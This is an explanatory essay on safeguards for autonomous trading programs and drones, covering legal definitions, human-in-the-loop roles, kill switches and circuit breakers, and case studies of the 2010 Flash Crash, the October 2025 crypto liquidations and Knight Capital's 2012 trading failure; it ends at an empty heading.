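# Limits and safeguards for autonomous drones and automated trading

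## What makes a drone or a trading program autonomous

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions for some period without a person approving each one. Examples include programs that trade on financial markets, some drones (aircraft with no pilot on board), and some weapons that find their own targets and fire on them. These systems act faster than a person can check them. Their failures have killed people and lost money, so regulators, engineers and armed forces have limited what these systems may do and built in ways to stop them.

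Professional trading without computer algorithms is now an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority, which oversees the EU's financial markets. The briefing gives no percentage. Autonomous weapons are harder to count, partly because any count depends on how "autonomous" is defined. The best-known is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the United States Navy developed Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Newer uses are less certain. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but the organization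 campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, and the reports don't establish how many are in use.

### The loop and its speed

Trading programs and drones run the same basic loop. They take measurements, compute a response, carry it out and measure again. A trading program reads prices and orders from an exchange, then places, changes or cancels its own orders, which alters the market it reads next. A drone reads its gyroscopes, its satellite position and perhaps a camera, then changes its rotor speeds. Sari describes a longer loop for Phalanx, which searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the cycle.

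Trading has the fastest of these loops. The economists Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied message records from the London Stock Exchange and found that races between several firms to act on the same price change most commonly last 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The flight software of a small multirotor drone typically corrects the aircraft's rotation several hundred to a thousand times a second, and its position some tens of times a second. An alert person takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. If the signal is unexpected and the person must first work out what it means, the response will probably take a second or more.

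A program that responds in ten microseconds could respond 25,000 times in a quarter of a second. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers nearly 4 metres in that time, and more than 22 metres in a second and a half.

Many trading programs are slow. One that splits a pension fund's large purchase into small orders may run all day. And nobody wants to approve each change in a drone's rotor speed. Safety depends on whether a person can notice, understand and stop a wrong action before it does serious harm. A supervisor may have half a minute to respond to a drone drifting off its route over farmland, but almost no time to respond to a program sending bad orders into a busy market.

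### Remote control, automation and autonomy

The software in an autonomous system chooses actions based on information from its sensors or data feeds, within bounds that people set, and its operators do not know in advance exactly what it will do. An automated system follows steps that a person fixed beforehand, as when a drone flies to a list of map points in order or a program forwards every order to the same exchange. A drone flown from a distant control station is remote-controlled rather than autonomous, because a person watches the camera picture and decides where it goes.

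Automation and autonomy differ by degree, and governments have drawn the line between them in very different places. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) distinguishes a "standard" view from a "demanding" one. On the standard view, which the United States Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross share, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input. This includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals and even landmines. The demanding view requires much more. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood object that the ministry appears to have shaped this definition to suit a political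 aim. They want a definition that does not presuppose whether such weapons already exist. Their approach is better for a study of accidents, because machines that cannot understand intent have caused serious ones.

A machine can also be autonomous in some functions and not in others. A drone may hold its height, avoid trees and find its way home while a person picks every target. This distinction matters to governments. According to a United Nations transcript of talks in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate put on record that the experts' text did not rule out autonomous navigation and self-protection within mission limits that a human had authorised.

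Even the choice of a target is divided between a person and a machine. In Sari's example, an operator sets the category by instructing a weapon to find enemy vehicles that match certain parameters, and the weapon then searches its area and chooses specific vehicles that fit. Sari concludes that target selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon.

### Two legal definitions

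MiFID II, the EU directive that governs trading in shares, bonds, derivatives and other financial instruments, defines algorithmic trading in article 4(1)(39). The definition, as reproduced in ESMA's *Article 4 Definitions*, covers trading in which a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention. Those parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to exchanges, confirm them or process completed trades.

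This definition does not depend on speed. The directive's next paragraph includes speed in describing a narrower class, high-frequency trading. In high-frequency trading, the firm uses infrastructure meant to cut delay, such as computers housed alongside the exchange's own, and its system sends messages at a high rate and handles individual orders without human intervention.

Trading falls within the general definition if a program determines even one parameter of an order. According to ESMA, this applies even when a trader authorises each order before the firm sends it, because the program has still determined some of the order's terms. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that no algorithm then executes the trade.

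There is no binding international definition of an autonomous weapon. The closest is a description that government experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under that description, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), weapons and other technology that work together count as a lethal autonomous weapon system if the whole is "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

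The description covers what a weapon is "capable of" doing. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks said that neither the purpose for which engineers designed a system nor its primary function makes any difference. A weapon with a fully automatic mode therefore seems to fit the description even when its crew approves every shot. The chair also distinguished between people choosing a particular enemy formation to attack, which counts as a human choice of target, and people giving the machine a class of targets. If the machine decides which members of the class to attack, the weapon still fits the description.

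Critics say the wording is too broad. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft negotiated by the same experts, referred to a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components. EJIL: Talk! points out that without those words, a sensor or data processor somewhere on a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could supply one with data. Lundgren and Wood object that the phrase on loss of life excludes very little, because a system built only to shoot down equipment can also kill, for instance when the debris lands on a town. Both criticisms look right as readings of the text, and the experts left the description open to later change.

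The military and financial definitions treat human approval differently. An armed drone that cannot fire until its operator confirms the target is not an autonomous weapon, but using a program that cannot send an order until a trader confirms it still counts as algorithmic trading. The difference makes sense because the financial definition determines whose software must undergo testing and controls, and a program can compute a disastrous price that a busy trader accepts with a click.

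### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's role by its position relative to the loop. A person *in* the loop must approve each action. Examples are a trader who confirms every order and a drone operator who must accept a target marked by software before the drone can attack it.

A person *on* the loop can only watch and intervene. Staff at a trading firm may monitor a program that quotes prices all day, receive alerts when something looks odd and cancel its orders if needed. A supervisor may likewise watch several delivery drones that fly themselves and order one home. A system supervised in this way can still be autonomous. The American definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, expressly includes weapons that operators can override, as long as the weapons can select and engage targets without further input.

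A person *out of* the loop does neither. An amateur investor who sleeps while a trading program runs is out of the loop. So is the crew that launches a Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles an area until it detects a radar and then dives into the radar.

The labels describe formal arrangements, which can differ from practice. Someone who has two seconds to approve each of hundreds of actions is formally in the loop but may add little oversight. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts *automation bias*. A supervisor who can only intervene after the damage is done is, in practice, out of the loop. A person can also be out of the loop for each order a fast program sends but on the loop for the program's conduct over an afternoon.

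### Limits, switches and pauses

Designers build checks into the system where people are too slow to catch each bad action. A **hard limit** is a bound that the system enforces and its user cannot override. EU rules require trading firms to block orders above a maximum value or volume, or outside a set price range. ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trading desk can lift it or avoid it by splitting the order. An autopilot that will not cross a programmed boundary also has a hard limit. A **soft limit** only triggers a warning, and the trader or pilot can still proceed. ESMA recommends that traders have to make some deliberate effort to do so, such as retyping the order.

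A **kill switch** stops one system, or all of one firm's systems, at once. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a trading firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately and to identify which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. The switch does not undo completed trades, so a firm can still own a large quantity of shares it never meant to buy after using it.

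That is why designers also need a **safe state**, the condition to which a system should return when something goes wrong. For a trading program, this usually means it stops sending orders. A drone can't just shut off its motors in mid-air, because it would fall. Its safe state may be to hover, fly home or land, depending on what is underneath it and which part has failed. Some designs leave the decision to a **run-time monitor**, a simple, well-tested component that checks a more complicated one and takes over when the complicated one goes outside set bounds.

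An exchange uses a **circuit breaker** to pause the whole market, or trading in one security, when prices move too far too fast. This can work even when every firm is obeying its own limits and their combined trading causes the problem. Exchanges also have a kill switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to cancel a member's orders when, for example, the order book contains erroneous duplicates. Two armies flying drones over the same front have no comparable intermediary that can impose a pause.

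### Perrow's account of accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow set out the most influential explanation of why such systems fail despite their safeguards. The book predates nearly all of them and draws on his study of the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out as if it had closed, because the light showed the command sent to the valve and not the valve's position. The operators believed that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that it needed. Together, these small failures produced a situation that nobody in the control room understood.

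Perrow argued that a system with both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling* will have an accident sooner or later, even with good staff and good equipment. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that there is so little slack between parts that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Small failures happen in every system, but complexity lets them combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling lets the combination spread while people are still trying to understand it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

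A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect one another in many ways, but a problem in one can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Modern markets are both complex and tightly coupled, since programs from many firms react to one another's orders within microseconds and no firm can inspect the others' code. A single drone over an empty field is much simpler, but a drone among other aircraft, jammers and air defences begins to resemble the market.

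On Perrow's account, a circuit breaker helps by loosening the coupling between parts of a system, because it gives people time to find out what is happening. A hard limit caps what any one part can pass on to the rest. But Perrow also warned that safety devices are parts of the system too, and can fail, mislead their users or interact with the other parts, as the light at Three Mile Island did.

Critics of Perrow's theory point to organisations that seem to defy it. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and the freedom of junior staff to halt an operation. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993)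 and sided more with Perrow, because he found many close calls behind an apparently clean record. The theory is still hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling and both are easy to find after an accident. The Berkeley findings also depend on crews having time to notice trouble and halt the operation, and the fastest machines act too quickly for that.

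## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the trading halts that followed

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. No news explained the fall. The episode, which traders call the Flash Crash, led the United States to redesign its circuit breakers.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash. Their staffs released joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Those findings remain the official account.

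The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth roughly $50,000 at the time. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall, and the E-mini's price usually moves slightly before the prices of the shares in the index.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day. According to the staff report, the value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. New York time.

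At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute "without regard to price or time", according to the staff report quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*. When the company sold a similar amount earlier that year, its traders took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program finished in about 20 minutes.

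The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell quickly and hold little at any moment. By 2:41 they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they began to sell the excess. The price fell 3% in four minutes. The high-frequency traders then passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which the staff report called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but on balance bought only about 200.

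At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, under 1% of that morning's level, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had set the software to do this when a chain of orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points at once. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then held an auction to set a single reopening price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

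Many shares kept falling. Trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check the data for errors. Stopping is a sensible safe state for one firm, but when many firms stopped at once, few buyers were left. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as one cent that dealers had posted only because they were required to quote a price. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's *The Flash Crash* (2016).

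The New York Stock Exchange had its own way to slow trading in a stock. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, New York switched Accenture, Procter & Gamble and 3M out of normal automatic trading at various times between 2:45:52 and 2:50:36. This was little use because a dozen other exchanges traded the same shares. Brokers' systems sent the orders to those exchanges, where there may have been even fewer buyers, and the shares fell further.

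By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. Trades inside that cutoff stood, so someone who had sold at a 59% loss got nothing back. Because the exchanges chose the cutoff afterwards, they also made it riskier to buy in the next crash. A trader who buys a collapsing share and sells something else to balance the risk can lose heavily if the exchange cancels only the purchase.

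### Why the program sped up

A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume sells more only when the market is busier, but this is less cautious than it seems. Volume counts every trade, including those in which the same contract passes from one program to another, so it can be high even when no one wants to keep what the program is selling.

Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and that the program sells 9% of the previous minute's total. It starts by selling 900. If the buyers keep them, the total rises to 10,900, and the program sells 981 in the next minute. If high-frequency traders instead buy the 900 and resell each contract five times among themselves, they add 4,500 trades, which brings the total to 15,400. The program then sells 1,386, over 50% more than in the first minute, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared.

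| Resales of each contract | Sold in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Rate at which sales settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 a minute |
| Five | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,957 a minute |
| Ten | 900 | 1,791 | 2,673 | 90,000 a minute |

If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, other investors trade *V* contracts, and each contract the program sells changes hands another *k* times, the program sells 0.09 × (*V* + (1 + *k*)*s*) contracts in the next minute. Its sales per minute level off only if 0.09 × (1 + *k*) is less than 1, which allows up to about ten resales per contract. With more resales, its sales keep growing until it runs out of contracts.

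This is only a sketch of the feedback, since real traders do not resell every contract the same number of times, but it suggests a simple remedy. A hard limit of 1,000 contracts a minute would have spread the sale over at least 75 minutes, no matter how much other programs traded, and a minimum price would have stopped the program during the worst of the fall.

### What caused the crash

According to the official explanation, the large sale hit a nervous market with too few buyers, and the high-frequency traders' response made matters worse. Kirilenko and colleagues, whose early analysis contributed to that explanation, had records of every E-mini trade that identified the accounts on both sides. They picked out 16 high-frequency accounts from trading on the previous three days and found that those accounts behaved mostly the same way during the crash. The accounts never held more than about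 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, but the statistical relation between price changes and their holdings barely changed as prices fell.

*The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), an earlier version of the same paper, was more critical of high-frequency traders and concluded that they did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The two findings are compatible because a program that always sells once it holds a few thousand contracts does little harm on a normal day but can add to a collapse when everyone else is selling too. Such a program would be working as designed, so regulators looking for a malfunction would not have found one.

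The size of the sale is a harder problem for the official account. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used a formula based on about 400,000 orders in individual shares to estimate how far a sale should move prices, given its size and the market's usual volume and volatility. For the 2010 sale, the formula predicts a fall of 0.61%, but prices fell 5.12%. It was much closer for the French bank Société Générale's sales in January 2008, predicting a fall of 10.79% against an actual fall of 9.44%. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the unusual speed of the 2010 sale may account for the difference. This would fit the feedback described above, but the formula leaves out speed, so it cannot test the idea.

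Another explanation for the crash is a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. When E-minis become cheap compared with SPY, a fund that holds the same 500 companies, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY, which spreads the selling across both. *The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) presents what it calls suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down before prices crashed. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen describes the large seller as a victim. The seller's program sold most of its contracts after the breakdown, when it had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone, and Yueshen estimates that this cost the company an extra $98.6 million to $229.8 million. The order of events suggests that the sale wasn't the sole cause of the crash, though heavy selling could still have contributed by exhausting the arbitrageurs.

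In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. According to the complaint, he used a program that kept large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the price approached, which made it look as if there were many sellers. Peterson (2015), in *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”*, gives the alleged profits as $40 million. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020.

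The guilty plea did not settle whether Sarao's orders caused the crash. By the government's own account, Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. An expert for the government argued that such lopsided order books move prices. Aldrich and colleagues tested this with the full record of E-mini orders and found little or no relation between orders that far from the market price and later price changes. They consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash and think the official explanation fits the data. They concede that nobody can rule out that a program was monitoring the market for exactly those orders.

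The large sale is still the best-supported trigger, but it did so much damage only because the market was thin and other programs greatly amplified the fall. It is less clear whether the five-second pause ended the fall. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported from a CFTC presentation that dealers narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices soon after the pause, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. Aldrich and colleagues found that, at about the same time, reports of SPY trades were arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label them as late, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders may have returned because they could now tell old prices from new ones, though Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary. The pause itself may have allowed the data to catch up.

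### How a single share halts today

A few weeks after the crash, Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the SEC, told a Senate committee about a plan to pause trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes on every exchange if its price moved more than 10% in five minutes. This stopped orders from moving to other exchanges, but the pause came only after a bad trade had already happened, and one mistyped order could trigger it. From 2013 the exchanges replaced it with a system called *limit up–limit down*, which blocks trades outside a moving price range.

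The range depends on a reference price, normally the average of the share's trades over the previous five minutes. The reference price changes only if the new one differs from the old one by at least 1% and the old one has stood for at least 30 seconds, according to the exam-preparation site CertFuel. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives the limits for shares above $3 as 5% either side of the reference price in Tier 1 and 10% in Tier 2. Tier 1 contains the largest companies and a list of funds, and Tier 2 contains nearly everything else. Cheaper shares have wider limits. The limits double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day for Tier 1 and for the cheapest shares in Tier 2. Until 2020 they also doubled just after the market opened.

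The LULD Plan's website gives the example of a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25.00, which nobody may trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. If a large seller uses up all the bids above $23.75 and the lowest offer to sell anywhere in the country drops to exactly $23.75, the share enters a *limit state*, which lasts up to 15 seconds. Trading can continue at $23.75 but no lower. If buyers take everything on offer at that price, or the sellers cancel, normal trading resumes, so a brief gap in buying need not halt trading in the share.

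If some of those offers are still there after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange. The listing exchange collects orders and reopens trading with an auction, and it can extend the pause if buyers and sellers remain too far apart. If the auction price is $23.00, that becomes the new reference price, and the new limits are $21.85 and $24.15. The share can then fall to $21.85, and trading can pause again.

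These limits would have prevented a one-cent trade in Accenture. But a share can still lose a fifth of its value over an afternoon without triggering a pause, if it falls slowly enough for the reference price to follow.

### Halts for the whole market

Exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The Dow fell a little over 9% on the day of the Flash Crash, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. Since 2013 the rules have used lower thresholds and the broader S&P 500, measured against the previous day's close.

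| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the two lower thresholds can stop the market only once a day. At its lowest point on 6 May 2010, the index was about 8.6% below its previous close, so today's rules would have halted all American share trading for 15 minutes. The halt might have prevented the worst trades, or it might have stopped a market that was seconds from recovering on its own.

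### August 2015, March 2020 and China

Limit up–limit down had its hardest test on 24 August 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower after a steep fall in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but that morning many shares opened late or paused, so dealers could not value the baskets or hedge their own risk. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded more than 20% below its previous close, although the index never fell much more than 5%.

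The pauses had helped to cut links that fund prices depended on. Some funds reopened far from a sensible price and soon paused again, partly because the rules for reopening auctions kept willing buyers and sellers from being matched. The morning's events fit Perrow's warning that a safety device can interact with the rest of a system. The exchanges later changed the reopening rules so that an auction cannot finish while a large imbalance remains, and the range of permitted prices widens as the pause goes on.

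The market-wide halts were first triggered under the present thresholds in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes and restarted as planned. The index did not reach the next threshold, a 13% fall, on any of the four days. On three of them it still closed more than 7% down, including a 12% loss on 16 March. The halts did not reverse these falls, and could hardly have done so when the bad news was real. They gave investors time to find money and enter orders, but the Federal Reserve was also lending heavily to markets that month, so the effect of the halts is hard to isolate.

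China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5% and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. The index reached both thresholds that afternoon. On 7 January it fell 5% within the first 15 minutes of trading, then fell the remaining 2% within a minute or two after the halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four days of use.

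### The magnet effect

Many observers blamed the failure of China's circuit breaker on the *magnet effect*. Someone who needs to sell today and sees that the market may soon close has a reason to sell at once. If enough people do so, their selling pushes the price down to the threshold, and the breaker causes a halt that was meant to be rare.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models how trading halts affect prices. In the model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy shares. Optimists can normally sell as the price falls and repay their loans, but nobody can sell during a halt. They therefore cut their debts as the price nears the threshold that triggers a halt, which leaves the pessimists to set the price, and it drops further. The circuit breaker narrows the day's price range, but makes prices more volatile near the threshold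 and a halt more likely. These effects don't depend on panic, because all the investors in the model act rationally.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. A working group of American exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that it found no significant magnet effect in March 2020. The exchanges were judging their own rules, but the data included all four of that month's halts. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) studied the single-share pauses introduced after the Flash Crash. It found that traders behave differently when they expect a pause, and that pauses interrupt short-term price trends and help the market find a price, but it did not find that they calm the market.

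Older studies of price limits abroad also disagree. In *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where hitting a limit leads to a short auction. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), Cho, Russell and colleagues found that Taiwanese share prices rose faster as they neared their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of a similar effect at the lower limit. A Taiwanese share that reached its limit could stay there for the rest of the day, so a trader who waited risked missing the chance to trade.

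The effect is difficult to measure because prices near a threshold are usually moving fast already. A convincing test needs similar falls in a market without the threshold, and these are rare. Still, the pattern suggests the design matters a good deal. An American investor who fails to sell before the 7% halt waits 15 minutes, and the next threshold is another six percentage points away. In China the second threshold was two points beyond the first, and reaching it closed the market for the day. But the breaker was not the only reason for the selling there, since the CSI 300 rose about 2% on the first day without it and then fell 5% on the next.

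### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges run day and night under many governments, and no rule lets anyone halt them all together. On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14% from its high that day, to $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, and some smaller coins lost almost all their value. ATOM, which had traded at about $4, briefly touched a tenth of a cent on the exchange Binance, much as Accenture's shares had touched one cent in 2010.

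Much of the selling was automatic. Many crypto traders borrow to take positions far larger than their own money would allow. A trader with $10,000 who borrows enough to hold $100,000 of bitcoin loses the whole $10,000 if the price falls 10%. Just before that point, the exchange's program takes over the position and sells it, which is called a *liquidation*. The sale pushes the price down, and the next most indebted trader reaches the limit. The 2010 sell program created the same kind of feedback, but it sold faster as volume rose, whereas liquidations speed up as the price falls.

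Amberdata, a data company, counted $6.93 billion of liquidations in 40 minutes and $9.89 billion over 14 hours. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, from the law firm newsletter SKrypto, gives a total of about $19.3 billion, with at least 1.6 million accounts affected. Exchanges have no common record that could settle the difference.

The exchanges' safeguards protected each exchange more than the market. When a liquidation cannot cover a trader's losses and the exchange's reserve is not enough, *automatic deleveraging* closes other traders' winning positions to cover the rest. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* names this as one cause of the spiral, along with high borrowing and frozen screens that kept some traders from moving money between exchanges. A trader who had balanced a bet on one coin with a bet against another could suddenly have the profitable bet closed.

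Bitcoin's spot and futures prices also diverged, as the prices of E-minis and SPY had. On Binance, bitcoin fell to $107,485 while its futures fell to $101,389, according to *Derivatives-Driven Unwind*. The paper attributes the spiral partly to the lack of circuit breakers. A halt on Binance alone would probably have sent sellers to other exchanges, as the New York Stock Exchange's brake did in 2010. A halt across all exchanges would have given traders time to add money to their accounts, but it could also have trapped indebted traders in their positions while the value of their holdings was unknown, the same problem that drives the magnet effect in Chen and colleagues' model.

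Wright, who works for the crypto exchange operator LMAX Group, argues in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age* that the crypto market broadly passed a real-time stress test, with nothing like the systemic breakdown of 2022. The claim is fair about the survival of the large exchanges, but it leaves out the traders whose positions the programs sold at prices that lasted only minutes. American exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of that kind after the Flash Crash, but no body had the power to do so across the crypto market.

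## Knight Capital and Citigroup: controls inside a trading firm

A trading halt comes only after prices have moved, but a trading firm can stop a bad order before it reaches an exchange. Regulators in the United States, the EU and Britain require firms to have checks that do this. In two accidents, the checks were missing or too weak. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker entered a sale thousands of times too large, and the bank's controls stopped most of it but let $1.4 billion through.

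An order usually passes through several programs inside a firm. An order management system records what the trader or customer wants, an algorithm splits a large order into small ones, and a router sends those to exchanges. Traders call the original a *parent order* and the pieces *child orders*. A firm can check orders at any of these stages, but an early check can't catch a later program's mistake.

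### Knight's unused code

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings, which remain the fullest public account.

Knight's router, SMARS, contained a function named Power Peg, which the firm stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The function counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have sent child orders endlessly if anyone had used it.

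In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old *flag*, a marker on an order that determines which code the router runs. Starting on 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. As a result, the flag started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

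The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, after orders for early trading had reached the router. An internal system began e-mailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 of these messages in the hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

At 9:30 orders with the reused flag started Power Peg on the eighth server, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Going back to the previous version is a normal response to a bad software release, but the previous version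 contained the fault, so the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion in 80 companies. It had also sold shares it did not own, worth about $3.15 billion, in 74 other companies and would have to buy them back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading, so other investors paid or received the wrong price. Knight's loss left it short of capital, and it merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following year.

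### How much an automatic stop would have saved

The 4 million trades covered 397 million shares, or roughly 100 shares each, an ordinary size. A limit on the size of a single order would have let nearly all of them through, so Knight needed a limit on the total.

The trades accumulated in an internal account, the 33 Account, to which Knight had assigned a maximum position of $2 million. But Knight had not connected the account to any control that could stop orders. Knight built up positions of $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in under a second.

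Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. Applying that rate and the average pace of trading to shorter failures shows roughly how much money an earlier stop would have saved.

| Time until orders stop | Unwanted positions | Loss at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 10 seconds | $25 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
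| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The early rows probably overstate the loss, since a small position is easier to sell without moving the price. A $2 million trigger may also have been impractical, because the 33 Account held positions from several sources and the trigger could have halted legitimate trading on a busy day. But Knight could have set the trigger at $100 million and still stopped the router in about 40 seconds.

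Knight relied on staff to watch its monitoring program, PMON, which showed trades only after they had happened and could not block new orders. PMON sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, but staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible because the account mixed positions from different sources.

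The SEC notes that Knight also lacked a control to compare the orders entering the router with those leaving it. With 212 orders going in and millions coming out, even a crude comparison would have caught the problem. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no similar safeguard.

### Software releases

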